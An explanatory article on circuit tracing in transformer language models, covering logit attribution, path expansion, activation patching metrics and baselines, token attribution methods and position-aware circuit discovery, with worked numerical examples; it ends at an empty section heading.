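# Mechanistic Interpretability as Circuit Tracing: From Input Tokens to a Model's Logit Prediction

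## What a circuit trace is, and what it passes through

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on data rather than from a programmer. Its developers can read every number in it and still not know how it arrives at an answer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) compares the task to reverse engineering, which means trying to recover human-readable source code from a compiled program.

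On one narrow definition, mechanistic interpretability is circuit tracing. A language model reads a text and gives every possible next token (a word, part of a word or symbol) a raw score, called a logit. A circuit trace identifies which tokens in the text and which components of the model produced one of these logits, and describes what each component did and how the components connect.

In *Circuit Tracing*, for example, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it continued with "DAG". Their trace has three main paths, which start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word activates components that favour its first letter in the right place in the acronym. Those components activate others that favour "DAG" as a whole, and these raise the logit of "DAG". Other components, active when the text is partway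 through an acronym that starts with N, also raise this logit. "National" has almost no influence in the trace. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it affects the output through the model's choice of where to attend, which their method does not explain.

### The parts of a transformer

Most well-known language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that processes text in layers. The text enters as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which had about 50,000 entries in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied. Token boundaries do not always fall where a reader would expect. An uncommon name such as "Ralph" can be one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph.

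An embedding matrix, W_E, holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the vocabulary. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at every token position. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it and adds something back, in two stages. If x is the stream at one position before the layer, then:

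x′ = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. Heads are the only components that move anything between positions, and each one does two separable calculations. Its QK circuit determines which positions it attends to: for the current position i and every position j up to i, the head computes a score x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights A_ij that add up to one. Its OV circuit determines what the head copies from those positions and how it writes the result:

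head output at position i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

(The letters stand for query, key, output and value, the four smaller matrices that multiply in pairs to form W_QK and W_OV.) Programmers usually implement the heads of a layer as one block, stacking their results and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as running every head separately and adding up the outputs, so an analyst can treat each head as a separate component. A head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so it copies a small part of what the stream contains.

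The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works within one position. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the size of the stream. The numbers in the middle are its neurons, typically four for every dimension of the stream. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and the MLP adds up these vectors, weighted by how active each neuron is. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a rough division of labour: attention routes information between positions, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts.

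After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the stream at the final position into logits. W_U holds one vector u_w for every token w. The logit of w is the dot product of u_w with the stream, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### The logit as a sum

Everything in the final stream got there by addition, and the dot product respects addition. The logit therefore splits into one term for each component that wrote to the stream at the final position:

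logit(w) = u_w · (token embedding) + Σ u_w · (head output) + Σ u_w · (MLP output)

The sums run over every head and MLP in every layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls each term the direct logit attribution of its component.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a model has a two-dimensional residual stream, one attention head and one MLP, and its input is "The capital of France is". Its unembedding vectors are (0.5, 1) for "Paris" and (1, 0.5) for "Rome".

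| Component | Vector it writes | Adds to "Paris" | Adds to "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "is" | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Attention head | (2, 3) | 4.0 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| MLP | (−1, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Total | (2, 4) | 5.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |

The logit for "Paris" is 1 higher than the logit for "Rome", so the softmax makes "Paris" about 2.7 times as probable (e¹ ≈ 2.7). The head supplies most of the logit for "Paris", but it supplies nearly as much for "Rome". The MLP contributes more to the difference between the two logits. The probabilities depend only on such differences, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

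We can split these terms further. A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so we can split its contribution by the position it copied from. We can also split an MLP's contribution by neuron. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how language models recall facts, uses both splits.

Transformers normalise the stream before each component, and again before the unembedding, by a factor that depends on everything in the stream. On a single run this factor is a fixed number, and the sum is exact when every term is multiplied by it. But removing a component changes the factor, and therefore all the other contributions.

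### From components to paths

A list of contributions identifies the components that wrote to the logit but not the input tokens those components used. For very small models, Elhage and colleagues traced the logit back to those tokens using an algebraic method called path expansion.

They began with a transformer that has no layers at all. It embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so its whole behaviour is the matrix product

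T = W_U W_E

This product is a table with a row for each possible next token and a column for each current token. The model has no access to earlier tokens, so it can at best approximate bigram statistics, which are how often one token follows another, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". The same product appears in every larger transformer as the direct path, the route a token's embedding takes along the stream to the logits without passing through any layer.

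Next they added one layer of attention heads and left out MLPs. The model is now a product of three steps (embed, attend, unembed), and multiplying it out gives a sum:

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

The factor to the left of each ⊗ describes movement between positions, and the factor to the right describes what happens to the vector that moves. Id means no movement. For a text whose last token is t_n, the formula comes down to this:

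logit(w) = (W_U W_E)[w, t_n] + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_nj (W_U W_OV^h W_E)[w, t_j]

Every term now starts at a particular token and ends at the logit. The attention weight A^h_nj also depends on the tokens. In a one-layer model, its pre-softmax score is an entry in another table, W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E, which pairs each possible current token with each possible earlier one. To keep the two tables distinct, Elhage and colleagues suggest running the model once to record where every head attends, then running it again with those attention patterns frozen. On the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

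A head in such a model implements what they call skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C", in which the current token B attends back to an earlier A and raises the logit of C. In one example, A is "Israel", B is "K" and C is "nes", the next part of "Knesset". The tables also explain some odd mistakes. One table links A to B and the other links A to C, but neither links all three, so a head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this kind in their models. This is good evidence for the method, because it explains the model's failures as well as its successes.

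Even in the easiest case, a one-layer attention-only model, the result is unwieldy. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the expanded OV table of a single head has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues consider these models free of "algorithmic mystery" in the same sense that a large database is, but nobody could hold all the entries in their head.

### Why the sum is not yet a trace

With a second layer, the list of contributions and the list of paths come apart. Take one head in each layer, freeze the attention, and write W₁ and W₂ for what the heads do to the stream. The final logits are

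W_U x + W_U W₁ x + W_U W₂ x + W_U W₂ W₁ x

The four paths give only three contributions, one each from the embedding, the first head and the second head. The second head's contribution is the sum of the last two paths, one in which it copies information directly from the token embeddings and one in which it passes on information the first head wrote. Direct logit attribution returns the same number however that sum is divided between the two paths. A trace therefore has to follow the causes of each contribution back to the input tokens.

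Following them is hard for several reasons. The number of paths through two heads grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number through three heads with the cube. Some causes also don't appear in the logit sum, because an early head can influence where a later head attends while writing almost nothing to the logit itself. Induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred earlier in the text, depend on an earlier head in this way. Finally, MLPs contain a nonlinear function, so we can't trace a neuron's activity back to parts of the input just by multiplying matrices. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis and called this a major weakness.

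A later component can also remove what an earlier one wrote to the stream. Elhage and colleagues had seen hints that some heads and neurons free up space this way, by reading the earlier output and writing its negative. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents a case in a four-layer transformer. Suppose an early head adds 3 to a logit and a later one adds −3. Direct attribution then lists two large effects, although they cancel out. Both numbers are correct as terms in the sum, but it would be wrong to interpret them as two reasons for the prediction.

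### Narrower and wider definitions

Some people use the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work less demanding than a trace. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses. The narrow technical use covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, and the broad technical use covers any description of a network's internals. Of the two cultural uses, one covers work by the community that calls itself mechanistic, whatever its methods, and the other covers all interpretability research.

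The choice of definition affects which methods count as mechanistic. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the broad technical sense, which includes probes. These are small classifiers that researchers train to detect some property, such as a word's part of speech, in a model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues require causal claims based on interventions in the network, so they count a probe as mechanistic only when someone uses its findings to change what the model does.

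Circuit tracing is closest to a definition that Saphra and Wiegreffe list as narrower than all four, a "complete end-to-end causal pathway from model inputs to outputs". They noted in 2024 that few researchers had adopted it and that it would exclude most early work in the field. Induction heads alone would not meet it, since a full account would also have to explain how the model recognises the repetition and how it gets from attending to the right token to predicting it. Definitions of "circuit" also vary in how much they require. Barez and colleagues use the word for any subgraph of components and connections that together contribute to a behaviour. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) requires the subgraph to connect the inputs to the unembedding and to be sufficient for the behaviour.

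Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, come to a similar standard from the philosophy of science. For them an explanation is mechanistic if it meets four conditions:

- Model-level: it explains the network's own output distribution, leaving aside the product around it, with its sampling rule, prompts and tools.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network, as opposed to convenient fictions that help a person predict it.
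- Causal-mechanistic: it gives a continuous chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps.
- Falsifiable: some possible observation would show it to be wrong.

A circuit trace aims to meet all four conditions, but the first three are each difficult for it. Because a trace is model-level, it ends at a single logit, whereas a long answer depends on many logits in succession. Barez and colleagues report that most current methods explain one token at a time and that summarising a computation across many tokens remains difficult. The ontic condition is difficult for traces like the acronym one, because Ameisen and colleagues built it from learned stand-ins for the model's MLPs, which they acknowledge may work differently from the originals.

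The demand for no gaps is most workable if it lets a trace describe a step coarsely but not skip one. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a complete causal account of a complex system would be too burdensome to be useful, so any explanation has to simplify. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves hold that an interpretation is always relative to a chosen level of precision. They also use intermediate steps to distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's as well.

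According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which dominated research on image classifiers at the time. A saliency map scores each part of the input by how much it matters to the output. One way to get the scores is to compute the gradient, which measures how much the output would change under a tiny change to each input. Another is to delete a token and see how far the prediction moves. On the acronym text, a saliency map might well give "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" high scores, but those scores would fit both a model that assembles the acronym letter by letter and one that recalls it whole. A circuit trace is meant to tell these apart. Ferrando and colleagues also cite findings that popular saliency methods are unreliable, because they disagree with each other and respond too little to changes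 in the model. The two approaches can use the same mathematics, since researchers also apply gradients to internal components to find circuits.

### Neurons with several meanings

A circuit trace could be built from neurons, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that might fire for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Saying that such a neuron raised the logit tells us very little. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed in small artificial networks. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. This causes slight interference between features, but if each is rarely active, few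 of them interfere on any one input. Polysemantic neurons formed in one of those small networks, and the paper notes that neurons in the first MLP layer of transformer language models are often extremely polysemantic. This evidence falls short of proof, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and others that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for every feature to have its own. Ameisen and colleagues call the mismatch between neurons and meaningful concepts a major obstacle to the whole programme. They and many others therefore build traces from features learned by a second network, such as a transcoder, although researchers dispute whether neurons are as unusable as this approach assumes.

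## Choosing the output to explain, the comparison and the input tokens

Before tracing a circuit, the analyst has to choose a number computed from the model's output for the trace to explain. It can be the logit of one token, the difference between two logits, a probability, the rank of the right answer, or a measure of the whole output distribution. The choice can change which components appear in the trace. Much of the evidence for this comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model reads text such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and should continue with "Mary".

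### The target

If the output to explain is the raw logit of "Mary", a component that raises the logits of all names, or of all tokens, can appear to explain why the model predicts "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the raw logit "somewhat unprincipled" as a target, but add that it tends to work in practice and that shifting the logits to average zero helps.

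The difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" avoids this problem. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a head that boosts every name. The model may need this head to produce a name at all, but the head doesn't favor either name, so its effect cancels out of the difference. Like a single logit, the difference can be split into a sum over components. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this metric the most when metrics disagree.

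The logit difference has two drawbacks. Tracing the difference between "Mary" and "John" leaves out whatever made a name the likely next word, so it can't explain why the model didn't write "the". The difference can also mislead when a model strongly prefers "John", because almost any damage that flattens the model's output will lower the "John" logit and move the difference towards "Mary". Checking the two logits separately shows when this has happened.

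Probabilities are easier to read, but they depend exponentially on the logits. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probabilities also can't fall below zero, which makes it hard to find components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda demonstrated this in GPT-2 small. They corrupted the sentence, restored one head at a time to its original value, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. In the corrupted run "Mary" had a probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. One head known to work against the right answer scored −0.022, just short of the threshold of about −0.027. With a stronger corruption the probability was 0.0005, and this metric missed both known heads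 of this kind, while the logit difference still detected them.

The log probability has no such floor, but it barely changes once the right answer is the model's top guess, and it can rise just because the logits of rival tokens fell. Accuracy and rank are worse for exploring a model because they give all the credit to the component that happens to push the output past a threshold, and none to components that contribute a great deal without doing so.

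An analyst can also target the model's whole output distribution. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ more. It reflects the effects of both helpful and harmful components, but also changes unrelated to the behaviour under study.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, put several of these targets into one formula for the influence of the input token at position t:

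influence of token t = ‖vᵀ J_t‖

J_t is a matrix of derivatives that describes how the model's final vector would change under a tiny change to that token's embedding. The analyst chooses v, a direction in the space of final vectors. If v is the unembedding vector of "Mary", the formula measures the token's influence on the "Mary" logit. If v is the direction in which a small step changes the output distribution most, the formula measures influence on the whole prediction. If v points along the final vector itself, the formula measures influence on the model's confidence, because a longer final vector gives a more sharply peaked distribution.

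Their translation example shows when a single logit is a poor target. Llama 3.2, a small open-weight model, translated lines of Dante's *Inferno*. For "mondo" it put a high probability on "world", so one logit captures that prediction well. For a phrase that means roughly "I pray thee to bring me to another's mind", it spread its probability over several words that would each begin a different phrasing, so tracing any one of their logits would explain an arbitrary choice. On tests that remove tokens and measure the damage, the distribution and confidence versions beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

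### Relevant compared with what

The text "The Colosseum is in" contains several pieces of information: the language is English, the sentence states a location, and the landmark is the Colosseum. A component of the model may process any of these. To separate them, researchers compare the text with a second prompt that differs in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda give three examples. A comparison with "The Louvre is in" isolates the components that process the landmark, and a comparison with "Il Colosseo è dentro" isolates the components that process the language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" isolates the components that determine which fact the model recalls.

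Whatever the two prompts share drops out. A comparison of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people. It misses any that establish that the answer is a country, because they do the same work in both prompts. The IOI sentence allows a whole range of comparisons:

| Names in the second prompt (original: John, Mary, John) | What changes | What the comparison traces |
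|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | Who gives and who receives | Identity and position of the recipient |
| Mary, John, Mary | The order of the names | Identity of the recipient, with its position fixed |
| John, Mary, Alice | No name repeats | How the model registers the repetition |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Every name | All components relevant to the task |

The choice of which tokens to change affects which heads researchers find. The circuit Wang and colleagues published for this task in 2022 has three "name mover" heads, which copy the name they attend to into the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", they missed most of these heads. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant of their method found all three.

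A second prompt can also fail to remove the behaviour it is supposed to remove. In the greater-than task, a model reads "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with two digits above 41. The original study compared such prompts with ones whose first year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, point out that the model still has to compare numbers in the 01 prompts, because 01 rules out 00 as an ending. Using a method that needs no patching, they found that the heads important for the original prompts were just as important for the 01 prompts, but less important when the year ended in 00. They conclude that patching is fragile. However, they did not repeat the patching, so their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a comparison can hide a mechanism if the second prompt also activates it.

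### Patching in two directions

Patching puts the comparison to work inside the model. Zhang and Nanda describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved clean value.

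They then measure how far the third run moves back towards the first. With LD for the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome":

share restored = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

To take invented numbers, suppose the difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 1.4 in the patched run. The patch has recovered 2.4 of a gap of 4.0, or 60%. If we also suppose that "Paris" and "Rome" are the only plausible continuations, we can work out what other metrics would give for the same three runs:

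| Metric | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.4 | 60% |
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.802 | 78% |
| Log-probability of "Paris" | −0.049 | −1.313 | −0.220 | 86% |
| "Paris" is the top guess | Yes | No | Yes | 100% |

The shares of components along one path overlap and can add up to more than 100%, because each component's clean value already reflects what earlier components computed in the clean run. A share of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the component alone accounts for 60% of the effect.

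The metric can also change where an effect appears to be. Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in the larger GPT-2 XL at different tokens of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower". The total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Someone who used only probability would be much more confident that factual recall happens at the subject's last token.

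The patch above, from clean to corrupted, is called denoising, and it tests whether a component's clean value is enough to bring the behaviour back. Noising goes the other way: the researcher puts a corrupted value into a clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the model needed that value. The two often disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with two tiny circuits in which components A and B both feed into C:

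- If C needs both A and B, denoising A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted. Noising either one breaks the behaviour.
- If C needs only one of them, denoising either one restores the behaviour. Noising A alone does nothing, because B is still clean.

In another of their invented circuits, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both token embeddings. Denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron, because its saved value already contains the result of the earlier steps. A researcher who only denoised would conclude that the neuron alone produces the prediction, and would be unable to trace the prediction back to the input tokens.

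Noising has the opposite weakness when a model has backup heads, which take over when another head fails and make that head look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 result in which such backups made up for about 70% of what was lost. At that rate, a component that normally adds 2.0 to the logit difference would appear to add 0.6. Tracing a circuit requires finding every step in a chain and every parallel route, so it generally requires patching in both directions.

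### Zero, mean and resampled values

Ablation also overwrites activations in a clean run, but the replacement doesn't have to come from a chosen second prompt. Zero ablation inserts zeros, and mean ablation inserts the component's average activation over a dataset. Resampling ablation inserts the component's activation on another prompt, so it is the same as noising when that prompt is a matched corrupted prompt.

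Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference on one prompt, 1.5 on average over the dataset, and −0.5 on the corrupted prompt. If later components don't react to the change, zero ablation lowers the difference by 2.0, mean ablation by 0.5 and resampling by 2.5. All three measurements are correct, but they use different baselines. Zero ablation removes the head's whole contribution, including anything it adds on every text. Mean ablation removes only the difference between the head's contribution on this prompt and its average, so if every prompt in the dataset should be completed with a name, the head's general contribution to predicting a name remains. Resampling replaces the head's contribution on this prompt with its contribution on the corrupted prompt.

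Zero ablation can also mislead because zero has no special meaning for most activations, and a component may never output it in normal use. Later components then receive inputs unlike any in training, and the resulting damage may come more from these unusual inputs than from the missing information. Ferrando and colleagues raise the same concern about random noise.

Zhang and Nanda compared exchanging a name in the IOI sentence with adding strong random noise to the name's embedding. On clean sentences, the name mover heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the recipient. Exchanging the name reversed the two people's roles but left this pattern intact. Noise split the attention almost evenly, with 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring a group of earlier heads that steer the name movers recovered the full logit difference after the exchange, but only about half of it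 after the noise. Zhang and Nanda call this tentative evidence that noise breaks the mechanism as well as removing the information, and they recommend exchanging tokens wherever a suitable substitute exists. The choice between exchanging tokens and adding noise also affects how faithful a finished circuit appears to be.

### Three ways for a token to matter

The IOI sentence shows three ways an input token can contribute to a prediction. "Mary" supplies the content, which name mover heads attend to and copy into the output through their OV circuits. The second "John" mainly affects attention. An early head detects that the name has occurred before, and later heads use this information to reduce the name movers' attention to "John" through their QK circuits. The words "gave a bottle of milk to" set the format by making a name likely. A trace of the raw logit can include all three contributions,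 while the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" largely cancels the contribution from format.

The first two roles can be hard to separate even within a single head. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, compare a run on the original text with one in which an end-of-text token masks the input tokens under study. If P is a head's attention weight and V the value it copies, they split the change in the head's output like this:

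change in PV = (average P) × (change in V) + (change in P) × (average V)

Suppose the attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the value from 1 to 3. The output rises from 0.2 to 2.4, an increase of 2.2. The formula assigns 1.0 of this to content and 1.2 to attention. However, 1.2 of the total increase exists only because both changed, and the formula divides that part equally between content and attention. This equal division is a convention, and dividing it differently would change their shares.

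Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, separate the roles by experiment. Their fixed-routing test perturbs input tokens but keeps every attention pattern from the original run, so any change in the output comes mainly from the content those tokens carried. Their dynamic-routing test lets the model recompute its attention, so the change also includes the effect of any rerouting. A token like the second "John" should matter much more in the dynamic-routing test.

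Methods for ranking input tokens differ in which of these roles they detect. Deleting a token and rerunning the model captures every role, but it can leave a prompt that no one would write. It can also miss a fact that the prompt states twice, because deleting either statement alone may change nothing, as with the circuit that needs only one of A and B.

Gradients avoid deletion, but the effect of a tiny change can be a poor guide to that of a large one. In the Paris example, the probability of "Paris" in the clean run is 0.953, and a small increase in the logit difference raises it by only 0.045 per unit. Over the whole range from −1.0 to 3.0, the average rise is 0.171 per unit, almost four times as much. A gradient taken at the clean prompt would therefore understate the importance of the landmark because the probability is already close to 1. Liang and colleagues deal with this by replacing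 the slope at one point with the average slope between two runs, at every operation in the model. Their token scores then add up exactly to the measured change in the output. Ferrando and colleagues describe a contrastive gradient method that differentiates the logit difference, so a token scores highly only if it affects the choice between the two candidates.

### Information flow routes

A third family of methods follows vectors back through the network. Ferrando and Voita published one of these, information flow routes, in 2024, when most circuit work relied on patching. Their algorithm starts from the final vector at the last position and examines each vector that was added to make it. It keeps those whose importance exceeds a threshold, moves down to where each one came from, and repeats until it reaches the input tokens.

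Importance depends on how close a contribution is to the total. If vectors z₁, z₂ and so on add up to y, then:

proximity of z_j = max(‖y‖ − ‖z_j − y‖, 0)

importance of z_j = proximity of z_j / (sum of all proximities)

Here ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. For example, the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (3, 1), which has length 4. The first vector is at a distance of 1 from the total and the second is at a distance of 3, so their proximities are 4 − 1 = 3 and 4 − 3 = 1, and their importances are 75% and 25%.

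The information flow routes method needs one forward pass and no second prompt. On 50 IOI examples it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated search that uses patching. Its routes contained most of the heads in the published IOI circuit, along with several that were active on almost every prompt. Those generic heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for contrasting prompts. *The Same But Different* (2024) applied both this method and path patching, which patches individual connections, to multilingual models. It also reports that information flow routes tend to find more generic components and larger circuits than path patching.

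The formula limits how well a route can explain a logit in three ways. First, the formula doesn't include the unembedding vector of "Mary", so the route explains the final vector as a whole and gives no special weight to what separates "Mary" from "John". Second, a contribution that opposes the total has zero importance, even if it changed the result. If (4, 1) and (−1, 0) add up to the same (3, 1), the second vector's distance from the total is 5, which exceeds the total's length, so its importance is zero. Third, the method treats attention weights as constants. It therefore ignores how the second "John" redirects attention, and includes that token in the route only if the vectors that carry its information are large enough to pass the threshold. Information flow routes are therefore a fast way to list candidates, and later work mostly uses them as a baseline.

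### Comparisons of token attribution in 2026

Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, and scored them in two ways. Evidence recovery measures whether a method finds the passages that people marked as necessary. The deletion test masks tokens in 20 steps, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracks how quickly the model's original response becomes less likely. A lower deletion score means a faster drop and a better ranking. The table gives results for HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

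| Method | How it scores tokens | HotpotQA: all evidence found | HotpotQA: deletion | MATH: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Perturbs tokens | 35.4% | 0.133 | 0.380 |
| ReAGent | Substitutes other tokens | 35.4% | 0.145 | 0.388 |
| Context Length Probing | Varies the amount of context | 64.6% | 0.101 | 0.362 |
| Information flow routes | Follows vectors back | 85.4% | 0.075 | 0.354 |
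| AttnLRP | Passes relevance back by fixed rules | 87.5% | 0.155 | 0.368 |
| FlashTrace | Follows influence through generated text | 75.0% | 0.033 | 0.349 |
| DeltaTrace | Uses average slopes between two runs | 85.4% | 0.028 | 0.232 |

AttnLRP has the best score for finding evidence and the worst for deletion. Information flow routes and DeltaTrace tie on evidence, but their deletion scores are 0.075 and 0.028. This may be partly because the HotpotQA evidence test ranks whole sentences by adding up their token scores, while the deletion test ranks individual tokens, so errors within a sentence affect only the deletion score. The model may also depend on words that annotators wouldn't mark as evidence, such as those that set the format. AttnLRP leads on evidence by only one question out of 48 (87.5% against 85.4%).

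DeltaTrace had the best (lowest) deletion score on 10 of 13 tasks, but the test gives it an advantage. The method divides up the effect of replacing tokens with an end-of-text token, and the deletion test makes the same replacement. On one of the other tasks, which required the model to retrieve eight items from a long text, FlashTrace had the better deletion score (0.352 against 0.429), although DeltaTrace recovered more of the marked evidence (13.6% against 7.7%).

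Huang and Chan identify a flaw in another common test, which keeps or removes each token at random with a probability set by its attribution score. A method that gives every token a high score keeps more of the text and can look better for that reason alone. They rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of tokens. With this change, their own gradient method did well on Llama and Mistral models when the test removed important tokens, but no method was consistently best when the test kept only those tokens. Which attribution method appears most faithful therefore depends on the test.

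Long answers add another complication because a model reads its own earlier output, so an input token can affect the tenth word of an answer by affecting the third. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, argue that attributing each generated token directly to the prompt leaves out this indirect influence. Including it improved the faithfulness of attributions by up to 40% on average.

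In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a large effect of the same kind in models that read images as well as text. In one example, the answer depended on an officer's cap, which occupied one of the image's 176 patches. Direct attribution ranked that patch 164th. Following the strongest path through the model's written reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd. In their deletion test on images and text combined, removing this summation worsened their method's score from 0.187 to 0.273.

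They also found that existing methods favour text over images. When a model correctly counted two dogs, neither information flow routes nor FlashTrace put a single image patch among the ten most important tokens. Many of the top tokens were option letters, punctuation and words from the question. Yuan and colleagues treat this as an error and rescale the scores of the two kinds of token according to how much the likelihood falls when they mask all the image tokens, all the text tokens, or both. Some of those text tokens may really be important, though, because the target in their main evaluation is the likelihood of the entire response, including its format, and a model can't answer "B" without reading the options. To trace why the model answered two and not three, it would be better to target the logit difference between those answers.

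### Keeping positions apart

A circuit for a whole task has to combine results from many prompts, and many automatic methods do this by adding up each connection's scores over all token positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) identify two resulting errors in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. If a connection scores +6 at one position and −6 at another, its total is zero and it disappears from the circuit. If a connection scores 1 at each of ten positions, it outranks one that scores 8 at the only position where it matters.

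They measured both errors on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 3.9% when they used a different sample of prompts. For the second error, they compared adding up the absolute values of a connection's scores with taking only its largest score. The resulting lists of top connections differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between samples of prompts.

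Their method scores every connection separately at each position. It also splits each attention link between two positions into three, which carry the earlier position's value, the earlier position's key and the current position's query. To score one of these links, the method replaces only the vector it carries with the corresponding vector from another prompt, recomputes the head's output, and uses a gradient to estimate the effect on the target. The resulting circuit can therefore show whether an earlier token supplied content or attracted attention.

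Separate positions are only useful if each one holds the same part of the sentence in every prompt. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the subject is one word, but "Black Plague" is two and would shift every later token. Averaging by position number would then mix the subject of one sentence with the verb of another. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, a list of labelled spans such as "subject" and "start year" that applies to every prompt in the dataset. They add up the scores within each span, average them over the prompts, and build the circuit from spans instead of numbered positions.

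On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the position-aware circuits matched the model about as well as the older kind, with orders of magnitude fewer connections. They were also smaller for a given level of faithfulness on IOI, in both GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B, and on a gender bias test in Llama.

Writing schemas takes knowledge of the task, so the researchers had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write them. Its first schema for the greater-than task put all four digits of the start year into one span. People had split the year into its first two digits and its last two, which matters because the model being studied only has to complete the last two digits of the second year. When the researchers also told Claude which tokens had high gradient scores, it made the same split, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human schemas.

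The spans must still appear in the same order in every prompt, so two phrasings that reverse the order need separate circuits. The method also sums signed scores within each span and across prompts, so opposite effects can still cancel.

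## Choosing the components: heads, neurons or learned features

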